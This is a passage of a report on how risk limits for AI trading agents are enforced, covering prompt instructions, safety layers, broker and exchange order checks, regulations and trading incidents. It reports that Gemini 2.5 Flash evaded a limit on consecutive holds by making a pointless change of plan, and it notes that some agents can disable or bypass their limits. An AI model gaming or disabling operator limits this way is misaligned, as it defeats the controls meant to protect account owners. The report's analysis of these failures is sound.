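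The software's cap also applied to each bet separately, even when the markets were related, and nothing limited the combined loss. On 11 February, one agent lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several correlated positions settled against it. All six agents lost money over the 57 days, with maximum drawdowns ranging from 16% to 31%.

### Instructions that agents misread

In the Alpha Arena contest, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Hyperliquid in October and November 2025. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published by the organiser, Nof1, describes the contest and the trials before it. In early trials, several models misread falling prices as rising because they read the price list as oldest to newest, although the prompt stated that it ran from newest to oldest. Reversing the list fixed the problem.

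The prompt also used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same quantity. Some models guessed correctly and others hesitated until Nof1 defined the terms. Misreading such terms can lead directly to a breach, because the agents calculated their own position sizes from available cash.

Agents also had trouble following plans they had written themselves. One bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take its profit at "+0.5%", which it miscalculated as 4,477.47, only 0.3% above the purchase price. It later noticed the mistake, couldn't decide which number to follow, and kept the position. A loss limit written as both a percentage and a price could fail in the same way.

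In another trial, the prompt allowed at most three "hold" decisions in a row. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got round this by issuing a pointless change of plan after the third hold and then holding again. Its reasoning included complaints about the rule, so this was not a misreading. The rule was meant to make the agent reconsider, but it only counted consecutive holds, and the model complied without reconsidering.

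One trade from the contest shows how much the models decided for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,259 in its account and already held $12,387 of XRP when it bought $66,949 of bitcoin, which took its total leverage to 7.7. It estimated that it would lose $997 if the price hit its stop, close to the correct figure of about $1,005. It kept to this plan through 443 consecutive decisions over almost 16 hours, until a target order closed the position at a profit.

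That account had fallen to $5,799 by the end of the contest, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Three others finished lower, the worst at $4,126. The models were following risky advice, so these losses are not evidence of disobedience. Nof1 had rewritten the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions and had introduced leverage, partly to stop fees from consuming small gains.

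An agent can also follow an instruction after its user has deleted it. In Barton's second fleet, one agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a deleted strategy and was still citing it three weeks later. The agents kept notes between decisions and regularly rewrote them to save space, although 40% of these rewrites made them longer. If a user lowers a leverage limit from 5 to 2, the old limit may remain in the notes and conflict with the new one. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, lost the record of what it owned.

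Newer models may not make the same reading mistakes as those in Alpha Arena, which are now more than a year old, but they can be inconsistent. Barton and colleagues took situations from their live fleet, removed the option not to trade, and gave each one to the same model three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The test didn't measure obedience to limits, but it suggests that one successful run is not enough to approve a prompt.

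### Enforced limits and remembered limits

The results are easier to reconcile when sorted by what applied each limit.

| Limit or rule | What applied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on each position (Naja and colleagues) | Engine | 97.5% of gross loss inside the stops; no protection for 13 days |
| At most five positions (Naja and colleagues) | Prompt; any block in software is unclear | 23 of 24 runs complied; one exceeded the limit for 28 days |
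| Twelve permitted assets (Naja and colleagues) | No effective block | 165 positions in other assets |
| Trading frequency, first fleet (Barton and colleagues) | Slider as a constraint | Text had a limited effect |
| Trading frequency, second fleet (Barton and colleagues) | Model, weighing slider against text | Text often won |
| Leverage named in text (Barton and colleagues) | Model | Actual leverage followed closely |
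| Cash floor (Wang) | Model, shown its cash share at each decision | Large fall in stock holdings in every pair |

Barton and Naja disagree less than it first appears. Hygentra's 97.5% mainly measures how well the engine carried out stops, and the August failure shows how the agents behaved without it. Barton's liquidations happened where positions had no working stop or one set too far away. The typical stop on Hygentra's agents was 0.8% to 3.9% from the entry price, depending on the agent, which is close to the 2% stop that Barton and colleagues tested, so in that respect Hygentra's fleet resembles Barton's with the missing protection added.

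Instructions worked well for Wang and badly elsewhere, and one likely reason is that Wang's agent had little to remember or calculate. At every decision, the prompt contained the rule, the current share of cash, the weight of each position and the state of the market, so the agent only had to compare numbers. Barton's agents had to work out the distance to liquidation themselves and then decide what distance was safe. Following a leverage figure named in the text was simpler, because the agent could copy the number into its order.

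Other differences may matter too. Hygentra's staff configured its four agents, while hundreds of users configured those in Barton and colleagues' study. Naja and colleagues assessed their own company's product and set the passing thresholds, although they published the breach and the August failure along with the good results. Barton and colleagues also studied their own systems, but reported that both fleets did poorly.

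None of these studies gave one agent the same limit first as an instruction and then as a software block, and counted every breach. That comparison would settle most of the question. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a paper on compliance controls for trading agents, cites RISCTrade, a benchmark with a related aim. Huang, Li and colleagues published RISCTrade in July 2026 to test how well language models comply with risk mandates when each trade changes the account they see next. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes simulated runs of one agent with its order check switched on and off.

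How far a developer can rely on an instruction also depends on how often the agent makes decisions. Suppose a model keeps a limit in 99.9% of its decisions and its mistakes are independent. At one decision a week, as in Wang's replays, it would break the limit about once in 19 years, and a test covering three years would probably show no breaches. At one decision every 15 minutes, the shortest regular schedule in Barton's second fleet, the same model would break the limit about once every ten days.

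## Safety layers that correct a policy's trades

A safety layer is a calculation that runs between the policy and the market, so it can block an order in live trading, which a prompt or a training penalty cannot do. If a proposed trade would break a limit, the layer replaces it with the nearest trade that stays within every limit, whereas a broker's order check would reject the order.

### Finding the nearest allowed trade

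Suppose the position limit is 100 units, the account holds 90, and the policy proposes buying 30. The layer finds the trade u that is closest to 30 and keeps the position within the limit:

minimise (u − 30)² subject to 90 + u ≤ 100.

The answer is 10. Mathematicians call this step projection, because it moves the proposal to the closest point in the set of allowed trades.

With several assets, the trade becomes a list of numbers and the calculation becomes a quadratic program:

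minimise ½ (u − p)ᵀ H (u − p) subject to A u ≤ b.

Here p is the policy's proposal and u is the trade the layer returns. The matrix H sets how much a change to each asset counts towards the distance between them. Each row of A u ≤ b is one limit, such as a maximum position in one stock or a maximum total purchase. If at least one trade satisfies all the limits, and H gives every nonzero change a positive distance, then exactly one of the trades within the limits is nearest to the proposal.

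The choice of H can greatly change the corrected trades. Suppose the policy proposes buying 30 units of one asset and 10 of another, but net purchases can't exceed 20. Equal weights reduce each trade by 10, giving 20 and 0. If a change to the first asset counts four times as much, the result is 26 and −6, so the layer sells 6 units of an asset that the policy proposed buying.

A safety layer protects the account only from risks that its designer has written as constraints, so the permitted trade nearest to the policy's proposal is not always the safest. Suppose the policy proposes buying 30 units of one asset and selling 30 of a related one as a hedge, and the only limit restricts the purchase to 10. Projection returns a purchase of 10 and a sale of 30, which leaves a net short position of 20 where the proposal had none. Adding a constraint that purchases and sales must match would reduce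 the sale to 10 as well.

### Slowing down near the limit

Plain projection lets the policy use all of the remaining margin at once. A control barrier function slows this down. It is a number, h, that stays at or above zero while the account keeps its limit, such as h = 100 − position. The layer then requires

next h ≥ (1 − a) × current h,

where a is the largest share of the margin that one step may use. With a position of 90, h is 10. If a is 0.5, the next h must be at least 5, so the layer cuts the purchase from 30 units to 5. The following steps allow 2.5 and 1.25, and the position approaches 100 without reaching it. Setting a to 1 gives plain projection again.

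The slower approach protects against errors that appear after the layer's calculation. If a late fill report reveals another 4 units, the projected position is 104 and the barrier position is 99. Under a leverage or drawdown limit, the unused margin can also absorb part of a price fall. But if a hedge needs 10 units immediately, it gets only 5.

The protection weakens as the position nears the limit, and a steady error can still push the position past it. In the table, the policy always requests the maximum, and the position grows by 2 more units at each step than the layer expects, perhaps because another program trades the same account. The last row adds a fixed reserve, requiring the next h to be at least (1 − a) × current h + 2.

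| Rule | Position after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 102 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| Barrier, a = 0.5 | 97 | 100.5 | 102.25 | 104 |
| Barrier with a reserve of 2 | 95 | 97.5 | 98.75 | 100 |

The barrier without a reserve ends up furthest over the limit because, once h is negative, the condition requires the account to remove only half of the excess at each step, while projection removes all of it. The reserve solves this, but if no errors occur, it holds the position at 96 and leaves 4 units unused.

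### Tail-Safe Hedging

Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, combined a safety layer with a learned policy that hedges options on the S&P 500. The policy trades the index and contracts linked to the VIX, and training aims to reduce the CVaR of its losses. The layer then solves

minimise ½ (u − p)ᵀ H (u − p) + cᵀu + ρ × total slack.

The term cᵀu represents trading costs. Slack is the amount by which a trade falls short of a barrier condition, and ρ is a large penalty on slack. The program has five groups of constraints, and only the first allows slack.

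| Constraint | What it requires | Slack allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier conditions | Quantities such as leverage, short positions and drawdown stay within their limits | Yes |
| Exposure band | The account's exposure stays close to the hedging target | No |
| Trade size | Each trade stays between a minimum and a maximum | No |
| Rate cap | Each trade differs from the previous one by no more than a set amount | No |
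| Direction gate | The trade agrees with every signal in a group by at least a threshold | No |

The direction gate can cause problems even when no limit is close. The paper recommends a threshold above zero, but the formula then prohibits making no trade. If two signals point in exactly opposite directions, every trade fails the gate too, leaving no permitted option.

Zhang tested the system in a synthetic market. The simulator generates option prices that allow no riskless profit from combining options, then derives index moves and a VIX level consistent with those prices. Trades go through a simulated order book, where large orders cost more and move the price. Stress tests changed the option prices, the link between the index and its volatility, trading costs and the time left to expiry.

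Zhang mainly compared the full system with the quadratic program alone, without the learned policy. The full system improved the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes and left typical ones about the same. Zhang also removed parts of the system in turn. A policy trained for average profit still kept within the hard limits with the layer's help but had worse tail losses, so the layer enforced the limits and the full system's training reduced tail losses. The paper presents these results as charts and directions of change, without a table of tail losses.

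The figures come from a companion paper, *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), which simulated the hedging of a 60-day call option on 2,400 price paths. The 97.5% VaR was 377.14 in the simulator's currency units, and the average loss in the worst 2.5% of paths was 396.67. That average was 3.60 (about 0.9%) lower than for a baseline controller, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 6.48 for the difference. The program in this paper chooses the hedge directly from estimates of risk and cost, so the figures are weak evidence about a layer that corrects a learned policy.

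*Tail-Safe Hedging* reports no violations of hard constraints whenever the program found a solution with zero slack. This is almost true by definition, since zero slack means that the trade satisfied every constraint in the program's own model. It would be more informative to know how often no such solution existed, but Zhang describes those cases only as rare. When they occur, the system penalizes the policy, logs the event and may freeze trade sizes. If the solver fails, the system switches to the baseline program. Zhang acknowledges that none of this guarantees that the account stays within its limits.

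### A drawdown barrier in BRaG

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) describes BRaG, a system that applies a barrier to drawdown. BRaG first learns to imitate a blend of five trading strategies and then trains on market returns. The barrier is the maximum drawdown minus the current drawdown, and each day's trades may use at most 10% of it.

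Applying this rule requires a forecast of tomorrow's prices. BRaG estimates each stock's return as its average daily return over the past 20 days minus one standard deviation. Suppose the drawdown limit is 10% and the account is 4% below its peak. The rule allows the 6-point margin to shrink to 5.4 points, so the predicted drawdown can be at most 4.6%. That allows a loss of about 0.6% of the account's current value. If the average return is zero and the standard deviation is 1.2%, the account can hold at most about 52% of its value in stocks. A 5% market fall would then take drawdown to 6.5%, compared with 8.8% for a fully invested account.

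The researchers trained BRaG on data from 2010 to 2023 and tested it from January 2024 to September 2025, using 30 stocks in each of four markets. On average over five runs, it earned more than each of the 16 comparison strategies in every market.

| Market | BRaG: return | BRaG: maximum drawdown | Market index: maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| US (Dow Jones) | 54.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| UK (FTSE 100) | 64.2% | 11.4% | 13.4% |
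| India (Sensex) | 34.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| Taiwan (TAIEX) | 106.8% | 28.4% | 28.7% |

On the Dow stocks, removing the barrier raised the maximum drawdown from 18.0% to 25.9% and barely changed the return, so the barrier clearly reduced risk. It is much less clear whether it enforced a limit. Orra and colleagues tried drawdown limits from 5% to 20% on the Dow, but for each limit they reported only the return and the return relative to volatility, not the drawdown. They also did not state which limit they used in the main tests. The drawdown in the Taiwanese test was 28.4%, above every limit tried on the Dow, so either the limit there was looser or the barrier failed to enforce it.

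One weakness is the price forecast. If a single stock's returns follow a normal distribution, they fall below the assumed figure on about one day in six. The forecast is more cautious for a portfolio, because it assumes that all 30 stocks have a bad day together. But it relies on the past 20 days, so it would allow large positions just before a crash that followed a calm month.

### A shield for large sell orders

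*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) describes a simpler layer, called a shield, for an agent that has to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two exchanges. Each minute, the policy proposes a quantity and a minimum price for each exchange. The shield cuts any quantity above 10% of the estimated market volume and raises any price more than a set percentage below the best bid (0.5% in the paper's example). These limits apply to each number separately, so clipping each one gives the nearest allowed order without a solver.

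The policy was trained on 4,000 simulated days and tested on 100 more. Costs are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the order's value.

| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost | Largest share of volume in a minute | Violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learned policy without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
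| Selling in line with expected volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Selling at a constant rate | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |

The shield added 0.10 basis points to the cost, or $100 on a $10 million order, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tightening the volume cap to 5% raised the cost to about 3.5 basis points, while loosening it to 20% lowered the cost only to 2.0.

The agent also had no violations when Borjigin and He raised the network delay to half a second each way. They explain that delay doesn't affect the shield because it runs alongside the agent. This avoids delay in the calculation, but the shield still uses a bid that is half a second old, and the order takes another half second to arrive, so a price within the band when checked can be outside it at the exchange. The volume cap has a similar weakness because it relies on a forecast. If the forecast is 10,000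 shares for the next minute, the shield allows 1,000, but if only 5,000 trade, the agent's share is 20%.

### What the guarantee assumes

A safety layer can guarantee that a trade stays within the limit only if the position, prices and fills it uses are correct. If the limit is 100 units and the record shows 90 but the account holds 98, plain projection takes the position to 108 and the half-step barrier takes it to 103. Both rules should also start from the worst-case position, which includes open orders.

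For leverage and drawdown, the layer also needs a sound model of the next price. Zhang proves that an account starting within its limits will stay within them if the program always finds a solution with zero slack and keeps a reserve. The reserve must be at least as large as the effect of the biggest possible surprise on the margin. A designer can choose a reserve that meets this condition for ordinary days, but not for a shock like the euro's fall against the Swiss franc in 2015.

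The guarantee can also fail when only some of the orders fill. In the hedging example, the layer returned a purchase of 10 units and a sale of 10. If only the purchase fills, the account has a net exposure of 10 units that the program never evaluated.

### When no trade keeps every limit

The leveraged account from the earlier example holds 1,900 shares at $90 after the 10% fall, with $81,000 of equity and leverage of 2.11. Returning to the limit of 2 requires selling 100 shares. If the market is closed, the only possible trade is zero shares, which leaves the account over its limit, so the optimization problem has no solution. Allowing slack in the limit lets the software return an answer, but the answer is a trade of zero shares and leverage stays at 2.11. If the stock opens at $85 the next morning, leverage will be 2.26 and the required sale will be 218 shares.

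Not trading is a feasible solution only while the account is within its limits, so it doesn't guarantee that a solution always exists, contrary to Zhang's argument in the companion paper. The same design forbids VIX trades for a set number of steps after each one, so a VIX position that exceeds its limit during this cooldown cannot be corrected until the cooldown ends. After solving the program, the software also cancels very small trades, including any needed to bring the account back under a limit.

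Even in an open market, constraints can conflict. Suppose the stock reopens at $90 and a rate cap allows a sale of only 60 shares per step. *Tail-Safe Hedging* fixes the rate cap but allows slack in the leverage condition, so the program would keep to the cap and leave leverage at about 2.04. For most accounts, the leverage limit should take priority over the rate cap. One response the paper suggests to repeated slack is scaling down the trades, which would make the necessary sale even smaller.

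Relaxing constraints in a fixed order of priority would avoid this. The program first applies the constraints that can't be changed, such as market hours. It then finds the smallest possible breach of the most important limit, holds the breach at that level, and does the same for the next limit. Finally, it chooses the remaining trade closest to the policy's proposal. If leverage ranks above the rate cap, the account sells 100 shares.

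A single penalty on total slack doesn't do this reliably, because it adds quantities in different units. Unless the designer rescales them, 0.05 of leverage counts the same as 5 percentage points of drawdown. Like a training penalty, it determines how large a breach of one limit is accepted to avoid a given breach of another.

Choosing the order is difficult because the most important limit depends on the position. In the earlier case of assigned put options, putting leverage first would make the account sell its shares, which could increase its maximum loss, so maximum loss should rank higher there. Drawdown is different because only later profits can reduce it. Once an account is past its drawdown limit, moving to cash can only stop further losses. BRaG's barrier condition would usually have no solution at that point, and Orra and colleagues describe no fallback.

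The simplest fallback is to block any trade that increases exposure and allow those that reduce it. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a layer for language-model agents that can allow, reduce or block each order. Each action is labelled as opening, closing, modifying or cancelling. A fallback could use these labels, but it should check them against the exchange's record of the position, because an agent may label a short sale as a closing trade if its own record wrongly shows that it owns the shares.

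### Whether a policy comes to depend on the layer

All three trained systems had their safety layers active during training, which lets the policy learn what happens after a correction. If the layer is added only after training, the policy might buy the first half of a hedge and the layer might then block the second half.

But training with the layer can also hide bad proposals. If the layer reduces every large purchase to 10 units, the policy receives the same reward whether it proposes 10, 30 or 300, so its proposals can drift away from 10.

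A penalty on the original proposal can counter this. Borjigin and He penalize proposals that would have broken a limit, even though the shield corrects them, and Orra and colleagues add a similar penalty for barrier violations. Zhang's system penalizes slack and solver failures but not ordinary corrections, so training does less to keep the policy's proposals within the limits.

Borjigin and He also switched off the shield partway through some runs. In one run, the policy had been trading within the 10% cap. Soon after the shield was switched off, market volume jumped and the policy sold about 20% of that minute's volume. So the policy had not learned from the penalty to keep within the cap by itself. But this doesn't prove that training with the shield made the policy depend on it, because the policy trained for use without a shield also broke the cap, reaching 15.3% of volume in the main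 test. A fair comparison would require training matching policies with and without the safety layer, then testing both with it switched off. None of the three systems' papers reports that experiment.

A developer can at least record the gap between each proposed trade and the corrected one. In the example with a limit of 100, if the policy proposes 12 units and the layer reduces this to 10, a one-step failure of the layer would put the account 2 units over the limit. If the proposals have drifted to 300 units, the same failure would put it 290 units over, even though the trades sent to the market were identical in both cases until the layer failed.

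## Order checks outside the agent

A safety layer often runs in the same software as the policy, so one fault can disable both. An order check runs separately, at the broker, at the exchange or in a gateway between them and the agent, and the agent cannot alter or disable it. The gateway must be the only program with the trading login, because an agent with its own copy can bypass the check.

### How a check handles one order

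The check reads the order, a current market price, the account's equity, its positions and open orders, and a list of limits. The positions and open orders should come from the exchange's reports, not from the agent's own record.

Suppose an account has $100,000 of equity and holds 800 shares of a stock priced at $100, with no open orders. Its position limit is 1,000 shares. The agent sends an order to buy 150 shares at up to $100.20 each.

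| Test | Calculation | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 150 shares | 500 shares | Pass |
| Price | $0.20 above a market price of $100, or 0.2% | 2% | Pass |
| Credit | $80,000 of stock held + $15,030 for the order = $95,030 | $200,000, or twice the equity | Pass |
| Worst-case position | 800 held + 0 in open orders + 150 = 950 shares | 1,000 shares | Pass |

The sequence of the tests doesn't affect the result, because the order has to pass all four. But it makes sense to run the size and price tests first. They need only the order and one market price, so the check can reject a mistyped quantity before it looks up the account.

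If every test passes, the check sends the order on. Otherwise it rejects the order and ideally returns the reason, such as "worst-case position 1,100, limit 1,000". It should also reject the order if a price or position is missing, because it can't confirm that the order is within its limits.

The agent's software must not treat a rejection as a temporary error, because it may then keep sending the same order or split it into pieces that each pass the size test. Splitting the order won't get it past a test of the total position.

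Even a correct rejection can cause a loss if it breaks up a pair of orders. The PRA describes how, in May 2018, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price for a client. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its €20 million cap. Staff saw only the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction, and staff did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. Citigroup's monitoring software had not shown that the two orders belonged together.

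### Counting open orders

The most common mistake in a position check is to count only the shares already held. Suppose the agent in the example sends a second order for 150 shares while the first is still open. A check that ignores open orders calculates 800 + 150 = 950 both times and accepts both orders. If both fill, the account holds 1,100 shares, which exceeds the limit of 1,000.

A check of the worst-case position includes the first order, so it calculates 800 + 150 + 150 = 1,100 shares for the second order and rejects it. The agent could still buy another 50 shares.

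In general, let H be the shares held, B the unfilled shares in open buy orders, q the quantity of a new buy order and M the limit. The check accepts the order only if

H + B + q ≤ M.

This rule keeps the holding within the limit in whatever order the fills arrive. Accepting an order adds q to B, and the test has confirmed that the new total, H + B, is within M. A fill moves shares from B to H, so the total stays the same, and a cancellation or a sale reduces it. H is never larger than the total, so it can't exceed M either.

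The argument fails if the check updates B at the wrong time. If two orders arrive together and the check tests both before recording either, it will accept both, so it has to add each order to B before it tests the next one. It should subtract cancelled shares only when the exchange confirms the cancellation. If the agent asks to cancel the first 150 shares and the check subtracts them at once, it will accept a replacement order for 150. The exchange may then fill the first order before the cancellation arrives, and fill the replacement too.

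Open sell orders shouldn't offset open buy orders. Suppose the limit is 1,000 shares and the account holds 800, with an open order to sell 300. A check that subtracts the sale would allow the agent to buy 500 more. If the price falls, the purchases may fill and the sale may not, which leaves the account with 1,300 shares. Positions can also change without an order passing through the check, for example through the assignment of an option or a trade at another broker.

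The drawback of counting open orders is that an order takes up part of the limit even when it is unlikely to fill. Under a 1,000-share limit, an agent with 800 shares and two open buy orders for 100 shares each, both far below the market price, has to cancel one before it can buy any at the current price. The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* mostly avoids this problem by sending only fill-or-kill orders, which the market either fills completely at once or cancels. However, it can't leave an order open to wait for a better price.

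### What US and EU rules require

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital later broke. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade securities directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or that give others access to one. It requires them to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit their financial exposure (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

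The EU's equivalent for firms that trade with algorithms is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. Article 15 lists the checks that a firm must run before an order enters the market.

| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Reject orders outside appropriate price or size limits, singly or over a short period | Price collars, a maximum order value and a maximum order volume |
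| Repeated orders | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Limit the number of messages; disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee restarts it |
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold | Block or cancel orders that risk exceeding the firm's own risk thresholds |
| Overriding a block | No procedure given | Only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, with verification by the risk function and authorization by a designated person |
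| Review | At least once a year, with annual certification by the chief executive | Not covered in this article |

Neither text sets a number for any limit. Article 15 requires a firm to include every order in its calculations as soon as the firm sends it, which is the timing the open-order rule requires. But this requirement applies to the article's limits on price, value, volume and messages, and the article gives no formula for a worst-case position. The US rule doesn't mention open orders. A firm could therefore run every type of check on the list and still miss the 1,100 shares.

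The EU rule on repeated executions is useful because it doesn't depend on the position record. In the earlier example of a lost fill report, the agent bought 150 shares on each of ten cycles and went from 1,900 shares to 3,400. With a maximum of three repeated executions, it would have stopped at 2,350, exceeding the 2,000-share limit by 350 shares instead of 1,400.

The US rule requires the broker to keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker can pass some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer, but it can't pass on the credit, price and size checks. A check written by the agent's developer therefore doesn't relieve the broker of its duty.

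However, the rule's financial controls protect the broker, and a customer can lose everything without threatening the broker's capital. If the owner of the $100,000 account wants to hold no more than 1,000 shares, neither text requires the broker to enforce that limit. The owner has to find a broker that offers one or put a separate gateway in front of the agent.

Exchanges also check orders. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to block orders with an unusual price, value or volume. The Vienna exchange, for example, compares every new or changed order with a maximum volume and value for that security, according to Wiener Börse's *Pre-Trade Controls*. These caps apply to each order separately, so they would also let both of the 150-share orders through.

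### Warnings and blocks at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A person made the error, but an algorithm executed the trade. In final notices dated 17 May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The notices describe in detail which controls worked.

The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. One field on the screen should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price, about $7,684. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields showed the correct total.

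A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without reading the full list. A second window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The basket contained one order for each of 349 stocks. The table follows them through Citigroup's systems, using the FCA's figures.

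| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejections on entry to the algorithmic system, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspensions during execution | 242 | $163 billion |

The other 42 orders, worth $24.6 billion, could have continued trading. The trader noticed an unexpected short position in a risk report at 9:07 and cancelled everything at 9:10, about 14 minutes after the algorithm started. By then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

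The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket, but they tested each stock separately. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, below the $2 billion cap per stock. With 349 stocks, that cap would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion, and even the later cap of $250 million would have allowed $87 billion. This is the same gap as with the two 150-share orders, because each order passes on its own and no check covers the total.

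At the time of the error, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion. The London desk had only a soft warning at $100 million, and its system couldn't calculate the basket's value without the missing price. The system displayed a message that the value could not be found, which the trader was able to override. The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket would have prevented the incident. A hard limit on each order's share of normal trading volume would also have prevented it. London applied such a limit, set at 95%, to orders sent directly to the market but not to those sent through the algorithms.

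The execution algorithm limited the damage because it spread each order over the rest of the day. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. A faster algorithm could have sold much more before anyone noticed. Another control was meant to suspend trading in a stock if its price moved too far, but it stopped only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic in March 2020 and never reviewed it.

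The PRA also criticized Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test with an oversized basket and no price feed could have revealed both the missing hard block and the warning that couldn't calculate a value.

### Limits in options-trading agents

A trading agent can confirm its own orders more easily than the Citigroup trader did. Wang and Saxena describe the broker tastytrade's interface for agents, which requires a trial run before each options order. The trial run returns a token that the agent must submit within 60 seconds to place the order. Since the same agent requests and submits the token, the procedure confirms that the order matches the trial run but doesn't limit the risk.

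Of the 22 surveyed systems that could place orders, 10 had a limit outside the language model. In 7 others, the agent could clear or disable the limit. Only 4 calculated the maximum possible loss and enforced a cap on it before opening a position. Of all 26 systems, 13 could incur an unlimited loss, usually because the agent could sell a call option without owning the shares or another call to cover it.

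| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Limit outside the model | Can reach unlimited loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces | 8 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Open-source projects with fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outside limits are less common among widely used systems than the overall figure of 10 out of 22 suggests. Wang and Saxena included every broker interface and every popular project they found, but chose the nine less popular projects for variety of design. Without those nine, only 4 of the 15 systems that could place orders had an outside limit. The two projects with the most safeguards had zero and three stars.

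A limit outside the model also has to apply to the right quantity. Four of the 13 systems with unlimited losses capped the order size, but a cap on the number of contracts doesn't limit the loss on an uncovered call.

Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the maximum loss of the whole order and of each leg alone, and reject the order if any of these losses is unlimited or exceeds the account's cap. The leg test would catch a put spread whose protective put doesn't fill, but applying it to every order would reject most ordinary spreads. With a cap of $1,000, the put spread from the earlier example passes as a whole, with a maximum loss of $400, but its sold put fails alone, with a maximum loss of $9,900. Testing the whole order is enough if the exchange fills both legs together or not at all, but the leg test is still needed if the agent closes one leg before the other.

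Some systems had checks that did not cover every order. The broker Webull's agent software included limits on value and quantity, but neither of the two functions that validated options orders used them. Most of Knight's checks ran before the faulty router, so they did not cover the orders it sent.

Human approval doesn't necessarily limit the loss. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation required the customer to approve every order an agent drafted, but both allowed orders with unlimited potential losses if the account had permission for them. A customer may not notice that a spread is missing its protective leg, because the order still looks like a routine sale that brings in cash.

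The broker's rules can provide the missing limit. Alpaca rejects uncovered options for every customer, so an agent that doesn't check for them can't open one there. The same code could take on an unlimited loss at another broker. The alpaca-options-agent project, built for Alpaca, reverses the usual arrangement by having fixed rules choose the acceptable trades first and letting the language model only decline them. It also sends each spread as one order.

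Wang and Saxena scored published designs, so a safeguard counted even if users had switched it off. The scores may therefore overstate how many accounts have a working limit.

### A deposit as the only limit

In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched Agent OS, a platform that lets agents built on models such as ChatGPT and Claude trade for its customers. An agent trades in a separate sub-account. According to tbreak, Binance does not limit how much the agent can trade or lose there, so the only cap is the amount the customer transfers in. Agent OS does set daily limits on agents' wallet transactions, such as $50,000 for token swaps.

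The customer can choose whether to approve each order, and Binance blocks withdrawals from the sub-account by default, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Blocking withdrawals would stop an agent from giving away its tokens the way Lobstar Wilde did, but it doesn't restrict trading.

A deposit limits the total loss but not the size of a position, because sub-accounts can also trade futures. With a $1,000 deposit and 20x leverage, an agent can control $20,000 of bitcoin, and a 5% fall is enough to use up the deposit. A deposit is also a poor substitute for a drawdown limit. If a customer wants to trade with $10,000 and stop after losing $1,000, transferring only $1,000 caps the loss but leaves the agent with much less collateral, which makes an early liquidation more likely.

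Agents now usually trade in separate accounts. According to Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*, at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live accounts in the first half of 2026, and all of them isolated the customer's funds. The Information reported that Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. Wang and Saxena recommend that the cap on such an account also cover borrowing, and that the agent never be able to draw on the owner's main account.

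The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the launch as a hazard rather than an incident because the OECD found no reports of actual losses.

### What checks cost

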